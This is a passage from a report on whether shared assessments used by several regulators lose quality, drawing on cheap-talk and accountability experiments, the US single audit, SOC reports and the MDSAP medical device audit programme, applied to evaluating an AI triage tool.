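| Heads: −10, +20. Tails: +20, −10 | 43% | 94% |

The second row shows harm from sharing. The sender had almost always been honest with the first reader, but became less honest once there was a second reader it had an incentive to mislead. The first reader's trust fell much further than the sender's honesty. These readers acted on the message 22% of the time, down from 97%. The 22% is hard to explain, since a reader who ignored the message and guessed would match it half the time. They would have done better to believe the message, which was still true in 80% of cases.

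In the last row, the sender wants one reader always to think "tails" and the other always to think "heads". One message can't do both, and honesty more than doubled. This supports the argument for taxing book income, which is that two opposed uses of a figure can keep a company honest about it. But the students could only say "heads" or "tails", whereas a company can be vague.

Most developers want every regulator to reach the same favourable conclusion, which is closer to the fourth row. In that case the theory predicts no change from adding a reader, and the fall that Battaglini and Makarov observed could be chance. Senders in their game also learn the truth without having to investigate, so the experiment can show whether people report what they know, but not whether adding a reader changes how hard they look for faults.

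Even an honest message may not help its readers. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* (Li and Peeters, 2016), an established firm had a reason to understate demand to two possible competitors. Its messages still contained truthful information, which the competitors picked up, but their decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than without any messages.

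Having more victims can also make dishonesty easier to excuse. In the three studies in *Careful Cheating* (2016), people cheated a group more often than an individual only when they saw the harm as a single total split among the group, so each person's share looked small. The parallel with a shared assessment is weak, because a fault left out of a shared file can fully mislead every regulator.

### Readers with known and unknown views

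An evaluator who writes for several authorities may not know what each of them wants to hear. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied how not knowing an audience's views affects people's thinking. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their answers to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and half afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts from 1, for a single consideration, to 7, for several considerations linked in complex ways.

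| Expected listener | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who had not yet taken a position, a listener with unknown views raised the score by 0.49 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the reported test. People who knew the listener's views tended to move towards them. Among people who had already committed to a position, having to justify it made their thinking simpler, because they spent their effort defending it. If the same holds for AI evaluators, readers whose preferences are hard to guess might improve a shared file, but only if the evaluators write it before the company has decided that the product is safe.

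A higher score means that someone considered more, not that they were right. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, showed how considering more can lead to worse judgments. They asked people to predict a student's grades after learning that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who answered anonymously moved their predictions 0.58 grade points away from the average, but only 0.32 points when the description also included irrelevant details, such as how often the student played tennis. Among people who expected to discuss their answers in an interview, adding irrelevant details reduced the shift from 0.62 points to 0.11. One of them decided that a cheerful student must be superficial and would therefore do badly.

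Participants who were held accountable also made more use of relevant extra details. Accountability increased their use of all the information without making them better at telling what mattered. An official who has to justify a decision and receives a file written for three regimes faces much the same task, because the one result that should settle the matter may sit among many irrelevant ones.

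These participants were not professional evaluators. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes an experiment in which working auditors and salespeople both distorted new information to favour whichever option was already ahead. Having to account for their decisions reduced the distortion somewhat among the salespeople, but not among the auditors.

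### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how many authorities would use a finished assessment, and no published study seems to have done so. Such an experiment would be feasible for AI. Researchers could plant a fault in each of several copies of a triage tool, such as a tendency to rate women as less urgent than otherwise identical men, and leave other copies without one so that they can count false alarms. They would give all evaluators equal time and the same questions from three regulators, then randomly choose which evaluators to tell that one regulator would use the report and which to tell that all three would. What the evaluators are told should be true, so people in the regulators' roles should actually use the reports.

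Detection is simple to score, since the researchers know which fault they planted. To score fitness for use, they would give each report to people who don't know which group it came from and ask them to use it to answer one regulator's question, such as whether women wait longer because they are women. The score is the share who answer correctly. A report could score well on detection but badly on fitness for use if, for example, it mentioned the fault in an appendix under an unhelpful name.

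Using the same questions and budget in both groups isolates the effect of having more readers. In practice, sharing an evaluation also changes its budget. A third group of evaluators could write separate reports for the three regulators, and a fourth could write one shared report with three times as much time. Comparing these two groups would show whether the extra time makes up for losing the second and third evaluations.

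The experiment should set evaluators' pay as carefully as the number of regulators who read each report. If evaluators receive a flat fee and know that someone will check their work, sharing a report may appear harmless only because those arrangements prevent the harm. At least some evaluators should depend on the developer for future work, as they often would in practice. To test whether sharing makes regulators less attentive, the experiment should also tell some of them that two other authorities are reading the same report, and record how many gaps they notice.

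Suppose that evaluators writing for one regulator find 60% of planted faults, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.45 and p̄, their average, is 0.525. The top comes to about 3.88 and the bottom to 0.0225, so each group needs about 173 trials.

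An evaluator who examines five copies of the tool provides less information than five evaluators who examine one each, because one person's results are not independent. A careless evaluator is likely to miss several faults. If the correlation between one evaluator's results is 0.2 (a guess), the required number of trials rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 312 per group. With five trials each, that requires 63 evaluators per group, which may be hard to arrange when qualified people are scarce.

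Detecting a smaller fall, from 60% to 55%, would require about 1,530 independent trials per group. With only 173 per group, researchers would have roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting it, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out a modest loss of quality.

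## Re-examined audits: the American single audit and service-provider reports

Researchers can still assess audit quality without an experiment by having finished reports checked again. American officials have done this with the single audit, a yearly audit that a city, university or charity submits for all the federal agencies that fund it. In 2007 they published results for a random sample, judging about half of the audits unreliable to some degree.

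### One audit in place of many

Until 1984, federal officials relied on separate audits of individual grants. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described that system to a Senate subcommittee in October 2007 in its testimony *Single Audit Quality*. Auditors worked to a haphazard schedule and did not coordinate. Some recipients went through numerous audits in a year while others had none for long periods, and large amounts of money went unexamined. Each audit also looked mainly at whether transactions under one grant followed its rules. GAO pointed out that an auditor who checks only the school-meals money is unlikely to notice that the city's whole payment system is faulty.

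The Single Audit Act of 1984 replaced these with one audit of the whole organisation. It first covered state and local governments that received at least $100,000 a year in federal money. Congress extended it in 1996 to non-profit bodies, including hospitals and universities. The Act now applies to recipients that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year. According to GAO's *Single Audits* (2024), recipients submit about 40,000 single audits a year. The recipient typically hires a private firm, or a state or local audit agency does the work.

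Many of the separate audits that the single audit replaced never took place, which matters when judging the single audit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the old audits reached 30% of the money and that 80% of them were sound. Then 24% of the money had a sound audit. If single audits test 60% of the money and half of them are sound, the figure rises to 30%. But if the old audits had reached 40% of the money, their figure would have been higher, at 32%. Nobody seems to have measured both the reach and the soundness of audits for the years before 1984, so a count of bad single audits can't settle whether the Act made things worse.

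Monaghan told the Senate in *Statement of Hugh M. Monaghan* that agencies can't visit every recipient, so for many recipients the single audit is the only independent on-site check on how they spend federal money. If that audit is poor, there may be no other check to catch the fault.

### What the auditor has to test

In a single audit, the auditor always checks the organisation's accounts and its list of federal spending, and looks at the internal controls meant to prevent errors and misuse. Detailed testing of whether the organisation followed each grant's rules is limited to "major programmes".

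The auditor picks major programmes by size and risk, under the federal rules in *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (eCFR, 2026). A city might spend $20 million of federal money: $8 million on housing, $5 million on roads, $3 million on school meals, $2 million on clinics and $500,000 on each of four small programmes. At this level of spending, any programme above $1 million counts as large. The auditor may treat a large programme as low-risk if it was a major programme in at least one of the last two audits and had no serious problems in the latest one.

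If all four large programmes qualify as low-risk, the auditor can leave most of them out this year. The auditor must look for risky small programmes, but needs to select no more than one for every four low-risk large ones. The major programmes must also add up to at least 40% of the federal money, or 20% if the organisation has a clean enough record. Testing housing and one small programme would cover $8.5 million, or 42.5%, and meet both requirements. The other $11.5 million would get no detailed testing that year, apart from follow-up of old findings. According to the rules in eCFR, an auditor will normally not find improper spending in a programme outside the major ones.

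So the agency that pays for the roads receives a valid audit report with no tests of the roads money. It can ask the city, normally at least 180 days before the financial year ends, to have roads audited as a major programme, or it can arrange an extra audit that builds on the existing one. Either way, it pays the full extra cost. This is a version of a common core with annexes, and it protects an agency that has a question of its own. But it also gives the agency an incentive to go without the extra testing, the same incentive that led the regulators in the free-riding model to contribute too little.

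If a recipient spends more than $50 million a year, one agency takes the lead, usually the one that gives it the most money directly. The lead agency advises the auditor, reviews the quality of selected audits and tells the other funders about faults. Smaller recipients have an "oversight agency", which must give advice but may choose not to do the rest.

Auditors also share a testing guide, the Compliance Supplement, which lists the requirements that matter for the largest programmes. An auditor who tests what the guide lists has met the rules for those programmes, so long as the guide is up to date. The 40,000 audit teams therefore don't each have to interpret grant law, but a problem with the guide affects all of them. The 2025 edition came out six months late, in November, according to Feldesman's *OMB Releases 2025 Compliance Supplement for Single Audits* (2025).

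### The 2007 re-examination

Fifteen inspectors general, which are watchdog offices inside federal agencies, took part in the National Single Audit Sampling Project, according to the PCIE Audit Committee's *July 2007 Audit Committee News* (2007). They drew a random sample of 208 audits from the 38,523 that recipients had submitted between April 2003 and March 2004. Reviewers examined the auditors' working papers as well as the finished reports.

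They gave each audit one of three grades. An "acceptable" audit had no faults, or only faults that did not cast doubt on the audit report and that the auditor could correct in future work. An audit of "limited reliability" needed correcting before anyone could rely on it. An "unacceptable" audit had faults so serious that readers could not trust the auditor's opinion on at least one major programme.

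| | Recipients spending $50 million or more | Smaller recipients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Audits in the sample | 96 | 112 | 208 |
| Audits submitted | 852 | 37,671 | 38,523 |

The reviewers weighted the overall estimates in the last column by the number of audits each group submitted, because they had sampled large recipients much more heavily. Smaller recipients submitted nearly 98% of the audits. The overall estimates have margins of error of between 5.3 and 7.8 percentage points at 90% confidence.

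The most common faults were gaps in the auditors' records. Many auditors had not documented that they understood the recipient's controls, that they had tested those controls, or that they had tested compliance with at least some of the grant rules. A few had picked the wrong major programmes or left out problems they had found. Readers can't rely on a test that has no record, although the auditor may have done it. The project team thought a lack of professional care had contributed to most of the faults in the audits that fell short.

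GAO called the state of single audits unacceptable and warned that the audits could give false assurance. It had reported similar faults in 1985 and 1986, soon after the Single Audit Act passed, so the faults don't look like the result of a slow decline over two decades of shared audits.

The project's reviewers examined the audit work on federal programmes but not the audit of the general accounts, which every funder uses. If auditors had been moving their time towards the common questions, as the theory of limited testing time predicts, the audit of the accounts should have been better than the programme tests. The project can't show whether it was, because it graded only the programme tests.

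### Why larger recipients had better audits

The gap between large and smaller recipients is 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 29 points, so it is probably real.

Larger recipients usually get money from more programmes, and probably from more agencies, yet their audits were better. This suggests that something matters more than the number of readers, most likely the resources of the auditor and the recipient. A big state can hire a firm with a specialist team and keep orderly records for it to check, while a small charity may hire a local accountant who does one single audit a year.

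Inexperience is also consistent with the proposed remedies. GAO had observed in 1986 that many auditors did not understand why they were testing compliance with grant law. The 2007 project recommended at least 16 to 24 hours of training before anyone could work on a single audit. Auditors would need that training just as much if each grant still had its own audit.

Oversight is another possible reason. The $50 million line that divided the sample was also the line above which a recipient has a lead agency, so the sampling can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having a lead agency. GAO's dollar figures help a little. Among the large recipients, the 61 with acceptable audits had spent an average of about $870 million of federal money, and the 35 with poor audits about $110 million. All of them were above the line, which suggests that lead agencies don't explain the whole pattern.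 (A few very large states could account for much of that difference in averages.)

Costello (2007), speaking for the state boards that license accountants, read the study more favorably, stressing in *David Costello Statement* that acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money. That is the share of money in the sample, which deliberately and heavily over-represented large recipients. Weighting each group by its share of all federal money audited lowers the figure to about 87%. This is still much higher than 49%, and it may be the more relevant figure for a finance ministry.

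For AI, a count by money or by users could be just as misleading as a count by reports. A thorough evaluation of a tool used in 500 hospitals protects more patients than one of a tool used in five, but it doesn't benefit the patients in those five hospitals.

### What reviewers have found since

Nobody has repeated the 2007 study. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) called for a statistically reliable estimate of audit quality every six years from 2018, unless the White House budget office (OMB) chose another interval. GAO reported in 2024 that OMB had not named anyone to carry out a government-wide review since 2007.

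Congress responded that December with the *Financial Management Risk Reduction Act* (2024), which requires OMB to designate at least one agency to analyse the quality of single audits across the government. The agency must finish by 23 December 2027 and repeat the analysis every six years, but the law provides no extra money. In mid-February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation to name a lead agency as open because OMB had given it no update. There has been no public sign since then that the work has started.

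The new review, when it arrives, may not be comparable with the old one. The current regulations no longer require a statistically reliable estimate, and both they and the new law let the agency use quality reviews officials have already done. Inspectors often choose audits that look wrong in some way, so combining their reviews would make single audits look worse than they are.

The rules may also change. OMB and 41 other agencies proposed a broad rewrite of the federal grant regulations in May 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*, 2026). Congress then delayed the rewrite in a funding law that runs until 11 December (National Association of Counties, *Congress passes short-term funding bill, keeping the federal government funded*, 2026).

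Individual inspectors general publish results for the audits they happen to review. In July 2026 HUD OIG (2026), the inspector general's office at the housing department, reported on all 51 audits that recipients under the department's lead had submitted between April and June 2025. It found deficiencies in 23 of them, or 45%. This rate is close to the 2007 result, but 16 of the packages were late, and 12 of those had no other fault. Nine had errors in the report, such as a missing opinion on a major programme, and six had errors in the data sent to the public archive. Only one recipient had to correct and resubmit its package. The reviewers had read only the submitted packages and had not yet finished their first two checks of working papers.

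Department of Education OIG's *2024 Summary of the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General’s* (2025) reports a higher figure, with some deficiency in 45 of 58 audits (78%). The office chose the audits by judgement and warns readers not to generalise from them. "Some deficiency" includes minor faults that an audit could have had in 2007 and still counted as acceptable. Thirteen of the 58 (22%) needed correction before anyone could rely on them.

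Reviewers found more problems when they looked more closely. They demanded corrections to 5 of 41 audits when they read only the report, and to 8 of 17 when they also read the auditor's working papers. All 17 had at least one fault in planning or testing. Part of the difference may be because the office chose doubtful audits for the closer check. But some faults cannot be seen in a finished report, such as a badly drawn sample or a test that missed a programme's particular rules. A regulator that receives only the final report on a triage tool would be unable to see faults of this kind.

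Finding a fault also achieves little if funders ignore it. Recipients spent $6.97 trillion directly from federal awards between 2017 and 2021. GAO's 2024 report linked $1.17 trillion of that to severe audit findings that were repeated over several years. It also counted 213 findings from 2015 or earlier that were still unresolved in 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* (2025) describes later GAO work that found agencies awarding new grants before recipients had fixed old problems. In some cases, auditors had reported the same serious weakness for more than a decade.

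Here the auditors did their job, but the readers didn't pay enough attention to the reports. Under the theory, quality falls only if readers are inattentive in this way. This doesn't prove that sharing caused the inattention, since an agency can also ignore a report written for it alone.

### A rough comparison with separate audits

The 2007 study had no group of separately audited recipients. The education department's figures include a group that comes a little closer. Of the department's 58 audits, 35 were single audits, mostly of school districts and non-profit colleges. The other 23 audits, of for-profit and foreign colleges, covered only the department's student aid programmes.

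| | Single audits | Audits of student aid only |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read the report only | 21 | 20 |
| – needed correction | 1 | 4 |
| – any deficiency | 11 | 17 |
| Reviewers also opened the working papers | 14 | 3 |
| – needed correction | 6 | 2 |
| – any deficiency | 14 | 3 |

Overall, 20% of the single audits needed correction, compared with 26% of the student aid audits. The gap is wider among audits that got the same kind of review, because the office checked the working papers of single audits more often, and reviewers find most of the serious faults there.

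The table shows that an audit written mainly for one department can also be bad, perhaps just as often, so anyone who cites the 51% from 2007 as the damage done by sharing is assuming that separate audits would have had few faults. It doesn't show that sharing improves audits. For-profit colleges differ from school districts in many ways, the two kinds of audit follow different sampling rules, and the office picked both groups by judgement. The closer review also included only three student aid audits, so one different result would change the comparison considerably.

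Some of the department's findings fit the idea that auditors neglect individual readers' questions when an audit is shared. Some auditors skipped a requirement that the department had marked for testing, without giving a good reason. Others ran tests that didn't address a programme's specific rules. But the most frequent fault in the single audits was weak work on internal controls, which matter to every funder. The student aid audits also had faulty compliance tests.

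Researchers could make a better comparison by following recipients that lose the option of having one programme audited alone. The rules give this option to an organisation with only one federal programme (outside research), provided its funder doesn't require a full set of audited accounts. Gaining a small second programme ends it. Reviewers could check the audit of the first programme before and after, using the same grades. If it got worse once the audit had to serve a second funder, and similar recipients with one programme throughout saw no change, sharing would be a plausible cause. Comparing recipients just above and just below $1 million in spending, the threshold for the single audit, would not isolate the effect of sharing. The two groups should be much alike, but those below the threshold usually have no federal audit at all, so the comparison would measure the value of having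 an audit.

### Reports on service providers

Private companies share assessments in a similar way. Suppose a payroll firm calculates wages for 500 employers. Each employer's auditor needs to know whether the payroll figures are right, but 500 auditors can't all inspect the payroll firm. Instead, the firm hires one auditor to examine its controls and gives the auditor's report to the employers.

American accountants call these System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the customers' financial statements, such as requiring approval for changes to pay rates. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses to include them, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. Both come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor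 also judges whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

A Type 2 report lets readers share evidence and still judge it separately. For example, an auditor might check 25 requests for access to patient records and find that nobody had approved two of them. A clinic might accept this while a military hospital might not. If both read only the auditor's overall opinion, they are over-relying on it, which can happen without any change in the rules.

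Even a careful reader can go wrong by assuming that the report covers more than it does. The company that makes the triage tool could commission a SOC 2 report on the security of patient data, and hospitals could reasonably use it. They would have to check several things first:

- The report will assume that customers do their part. If the hospital fails to close the accounts of nurses who have left, a former nurse can still open patient files, and the company's controls may be flawless.
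- The company may have left its own suppliers out of the examination. If a laboratory runs the underlying model on its servers, the hospital needs separate evidence about the laboratory.
- The period may have ended before the current version of the tool existed. A report that covers January to September can't describe a model that the company installed in October.

Nor does a SOC 2 report on security cover how well the tool triages patients.

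SOC reports are also harder for outsiders to re-examine than single audits. Most single audit reports are public, and a federal agency can demand the auditor's working papers. SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports normally circulate only among the provider, its customers and their advisers, and customers seldom see the working papers. Re-examining a random sample would require the cooperation of the providers or their auditors. The same obstacle would arise if AI developers shared evaluations confidentially with several regulators, unless at least one regulator had the right to see the test records and the duty to check some of them.

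## Medical devices: one audit or dossier for several regulators

Five medical device regulators already share audits and supervise the auditors. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a manufacturer can undergo one audit for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. MDSAP is more like a shared AI assessment than the American single audit of federal grants is, because each regulator has its own law and must protect patients from unsafe products. Any medical device manufacturer may join, including the company that makes the triage tool.

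### How the shared audit works

The audit covers a company's quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, make and monitor its devices. Auditors start from an international standard, ISO 13485, and work through seven areas, including design, purchasing and the reporting of accidents. For each task, the programme's audit manual, MDSAP (2024), lists the relevant clauses of the standard, followed by any requirements that individual countries add. The company must include the additions of every member country where it sells its devices, and may leave out the others. As written, these rules prevent the audit from testing only the requirements that all member countries share.

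The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, and the regulators take no part in the contract, according to MDSAP's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). Auditors also announce their routine visits. The factories in Gujarat had a similar arrangement with their pollution auditors, and it worked badly. The device programme does limit how auditors can compete for customers, because a formula sets the length of each audit from the number of tasks and an auditor can't simply offer a shorter one. The manufacturer has a full audit at the start, partial audits in the next two years and another full audit in the third.

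Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5. The scale comes from GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), the work of an earlier international group of regulators and manufacturers. A fault starts at 3 if it falls under a part of the standard that directly affects safety or performance, and at 1 otherwise. The auditor adds a point for each of the following:

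- either of the last two audits of the same requirement also found a fault
- the company has no written procedure where it needs one
- a faulty device has reached the market.

If the triage company had no written procedure for retesting its tool after a change to the underlying model, that fault would score 3 + 1 = 4. If a faulty version had already reached hospitals, the fault would score 5.

The 2012 scheme graded only faults under the shared standard. If a company broke a national rule that had no counterpart in the standard, the auditor listed the fault under that country's name without a grade, so the regulator learned of the fault but not how serious it was. The 2024 manual partly fixes this by having auditors record faults in product documentation under the closest clause of the standard, even when the requirement comes from a single country.

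Auditors don't always agree on grades. Winter (2018), in *Workshop*, collected comments on the scale for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most were favourable, but some said that auditors grade inconsistently when a procedure exists but doesn't cover one country. An auditor who counts the procedure as missing adds a point, which can raise the fault's grade from 3 to 4. The FDA treats grades 4 and 5 as critical, so the disagreement matters most for faults that concern a single regulator.

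The auditor then writes a standard report. *Medical Device Regulatory Audit Reports* (2015), from IMDRF, the international forum of regulators that designed the programme, requires the auditor to give evidence for what was in order as well as for the faults. If the report omits part of the quality system, the regulators conclude that nobody audited it. An AI regulator could usefully adopt the same rule, because a developer would then gain nothing by leaving an unfavourable test out of the file.

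Most of the regulators use the report as evidence and reach their own decisions. The FDA accepts it in place of a routine inspection but still inspects when it suspects a problem. Brazil won't use reports on a manufacturer that failed its last Brazilian inspection until the manufacturer passes a new one. Canada instead relies on the auditor's verdict, acting on the certificate rather than the report.

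The regulators also assess the auditing organisations every year. They visit head offices and watch some audits in progress, and their joint decision to recognise an organisation applies in all five countries. MDSAP's *Guidance for regulatory Authority Assessors on the Method of Assessment* (2019) includes an annex on auditors whose consultancy work may threaten their impartiality. Watching an audit shows whether the auditor can do the job properly, but it is a weaker check on whether the auditor does so unobserved. The engineering colleges in Gujarat tested that by repeating readings without warning.

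### The 2014–2016 pilot

The regulators tried the programme for three years and set targets for it. MDSAP (2017), the final report on the pilot, gives these results:

| What the regulators measured | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the prescribed format and content | More than 70% | 88% of 108 reports |
| Reports that every regulator could use for its decisions | More than 80% | 59% of 61 reports |
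| Agreement between regulators who judged the same report | More than 80% | Dropped |
| Audit tasks that needed correcting | Less than 5% | Met; nobody formally asked for a correction |
| Actual length of audits, compared with the formula | 100% to 120% | Met in the 16 audits that regulators watched |
| Canadian-licensed devices that candidate auditors could cover | More than 75% | About 95%, counted by manufacturer |
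| Canadian-licensed manufacturers taking part | More than 10% | Less than 5% |

The first row measures quality as compliance with a format, and the second as fitness for use. For the first row, regulators randomly sampled 108 of the pilot's 172 reports and scored each out of 100, giving more points for information that mattered more to their decisions.

The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because the regulators lowered the pass mark from 90 points to 80 in February 2017, two months after the pilot ended (MDSAP, 2017). They also simplified the scoring form in the same revision of the measurement plan. They may have had good reasons for both changes, but none are listed in the plan, and the final report doesn't include the number of reports that would have reached 90.

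To judge whether reports were fit for use, the regulators considered only those from February 2016 onwards that covered all five countries, because auditors had not finished their training in Japan's requirements before then. They sampled 61 of the 93 such reports. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Japan and the United States each judged all 61 against their own needs. Canada did not take part because it uses certificates. All four regulators could use the same 36 reports. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the share among all 93 was probably between 52% and 66%, well short of the target.

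Three of the four regulators still found enough of the reports acceptable when their results were counted separately. If the same 80% target applied to each, the fourth must have accepted between 36 and 48 reports (59% to 79%), because all four regulators accepted the same 36, and accepting 49 would have met the target.

A joint target is also much harder to meet than four separate ones. If each regulator accepts 88% of reports, and their objections are unrelated, all four will accept

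0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 60%.

For all four regulators to accept 80% of reports, each would have to accept almost 95%. So the 59% could occur without any one regulator finding the reports terrible. It shows that a report acceptable to most of its readers can often fail one of them, which matters if that regulator has no other evidence. The pilot had no comparison group of separate audits, so it can't show whether the four regulators would have been happier with their own reports.

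The regulators had also planned to test whether they reached the same conclusions from the same report, but they dropped the test because they review reports against different criteria. That is a good reason not to expect agreement on whether a report satisfies national law. But in the planned test, they would have judged whether the evidence supported the auditor's findings and grades on the requirements they all shared. Disagreement would have suggested that they read even the common part of a report differently.

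The remaining results provide little evidence about quality. The absence of formal complaints about the audit tasks doesn't prove that the tasks were right, and the regulators had watched only 16 audits. The 161 participating sites had volunteered, so they may have been better prepared than most. However, the regulators made one requirement stricter during the pilot. They decided to watch each auditing organisation at work three times before recognising it, instead of once as planned. Only three of the 13 organisations had completed the process by the end of 2016.

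### Repairing the reports

Many of the rejected reports became usable once the auditors supplied more information. The regulators then made the report template more specific and added two annexes to the audit manual, one on product documentation and one on sterile devices.

The current annex on product documentation shows why a single instruction had not been enough. Each regulator wants something different when an auditor opens the file on a device:

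| Regulator | What it expects from the auditor |
|---|---|
| Australia | A detailed review, to add to the sample of files that the regulator checks before sale |
| Brazil | The programme's usual method and nothing more, since the regulator handles all product registration itself |
| Canada | Confirmation that the manufacturer keeps evidence of safety and effectiveness, but no judgement on whether the device is safe |
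| Japan | No review against its safety principles, because the regulator or a certification body does this before sale |
| United States | No such file, although other records that American rules require contain most of the same data |

An auditor who briefly confirmed that a file existed might satisfy Canada's regulator without giving Australia's the evidence it wanted. A request for "bias testing" is ambiguous in the same way for AI assessors.

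Under the annex on sterile devices, an auditor with routine training can assess common sterilisation methods such as steam, but unusual methods need someone with a background in microbiology. The auditor may read documents remotely but must also visit the site. The regulators responded to weak reports by asking for more specialised work, which is the benefit that supporters of pooling predict. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 61-report test since these changes, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

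### How much regulators rely on it

The programme has grown to about 7,000 certified manufacturers (Bouchra, 2026, *Medical Device Single Audit Program*). In 2019 the FDA used shared audit reports instead of its own visits for 991 of 2,144 inspections (46%). Brazil issued about 55% of its manufacturing certificates based on these reports in 2020. In Japan, 250 of 759 applications to the national regulator used them in the 2022 financial year. Canada has required the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019. The EU is only an observer, and its guidance suggests that notified bodies use the reports to shorten periodic follow-up audits, not to replace the first audit.

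These figures measure trust, or perhaps convenience, since a regulator short of inspectors might rely heavily on mediocre reports. But the quality of a shared audit also has to be compared with what it replaces. Of the 324 facilities in Japan's applications that used the programme, 308 were abroad. Without a shared audit, a distant factory may get a review of documents or wait a long time for an inspection. *MDSAP in 2026*, a trade guide (Chen, 2026), puts the wait for a Brazilian inspection at two to three and a half years. If that is roughly right, an imperfect shared audit now could protect patients better than a thorough Brazilian inspection years later.

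Some regulators, called "affiliate members", use the reports without helping to run the programme. They include South Korea, Israel and, since September 2025, Malaysia. Korea can review documents instead of making a visit if a manufacturer submits its certificate and report. This free riding looks harmless, because affiliates save effort without reducing the full members' scrutiny. The weakness is that the audit manual covers only the laws of the five full members, so an affiliate has to check its own additional requirements by other means.

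No published study seems to have compared accidents, recalls or later inspection findings under shared and separate audits. The FDA could gather useful evidence fairly cheaply by reinspecting a random sample of factories soon after their shared audits, using inspectors who hadn't seen the reports. It would need to do the same at factories its own staff had just inspected, because a new inspector usually finds something the previous one didn't report. If the new inspectors found many more serious faults after shared audits than after FDA inspections, the FDA would have reason to rely less on shared audits.

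Companies complain mainly about cost. In *Barrier to Entry*, Kokavec, Meisami and Rotenberg (2026) blame the mandatory audit for keeping an implant for sleep apnoea out of Canada. They cite annual certification costs of $35,000 to $80,000, and say manufacturers told them the Canadian market was too small to justify the trouble. The paper is a commentary on one kind of device, and it doesn't count the companies that have left or stayed away. It also overstates the need to satisfy five countries' rules to enter one market, since the audit manual lets a company exclude countries where it doesn't intend to sell. Still, it plausibly describes a company abandoning a market rather than meeting its requirements. Kokavec and colleagues want Canada to accept foreign regulators' approvals, which would mean relying on another authority's decision instead of an audit that Canada helps to supervise.

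Several recent changes have extended the common part of the audit. In February 2026 the United States adopted ISO 13485 as the basis of its rules for manufacturers. The programme issued a new audit manual that month. The manual drops references to the old American regulation but keeps specific American requirements on matters such as complaints and records, according to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026). Chen reports that auditors must now also check how companies manage planned changes to AI devices. For the triage tool, auditors would check that each update stayed within limits the regulator had approved and that the company had retested it. In June 2026 European officials were comparing EU requirements with the programme's and drafting a joint report template, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full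 membership.

### The file on the product

A good quality system makes it more likely that a company will notice its mistakes, but it doesn't prove that a particular device works. Under the audit manual, auditors check that the evidence on a device exists, is consistent and supports the company's conclusions. They aren't expected to fully evaluate the data behind a regulator's decision on safety. *The Shape of Medical Devices Regulation in the United Kingdom*, in discussing Britain's plans to join, likewise notes that a quality system is only part of what assessors examine before a device reaches the market.

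At the triage company, an auditor would check that staff had planned a validation study, carried it out and dealt with the problems it revealed. If the plan never mentioned frequent emergency visitors, the company could pass the audit even though its tool gave those patients too low a priority. Regulators try to catch such problems by reviewing a dossier, the file of evidence on the product itself.

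Regulators have also tried to share a dossier format. The international forum behind the single audit publishes a common table of contents for applications. The table sets fixed places for the device description, laboratory tests, clinical evidence and labelling, with a separate chapter for administrative forms. Each heading can hold both common content and content specific to one country. A company can reuse a study without rewriting it, and a reviewer in any participating country knows where to find it.

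This is a common core with annexes. Unlike the single audit, a shared format doesn't commit a regulator to anyone else's judgement, or even to the same evidence, but every regulator still has to read the dossier. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* points out that an approval normally covers only the market of the regulator that gives it. The paper, which presents the views of diagnostics companies, argues that relying on a trusted regulator's review frees staff to monitor products after sale and is not a weaker form of oversight. This could well be true where regulators move the staff to monitoring, but a government could cut the budget instead.

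### Clearance by similarity

The United States also allows a manufacturer to reuse an earlier decision about a different product. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company can sell a low- or medium-risk device if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have had its own predicate, in a chain going back many generations. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, warns that such chains can make it hard to work out why the regulator accepted a device. Most AI medical devices in the United States have reached the market through 510(k).

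The 510(k) process shows what can happen when a judgement made for one purpose supports later decisions, although here the FDA relies on its own earlier judgements and not on an assessment shared with other regulators. Equivalence means that a device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* explains that if the predicate was unsafe or ineffective, the new device may be too.

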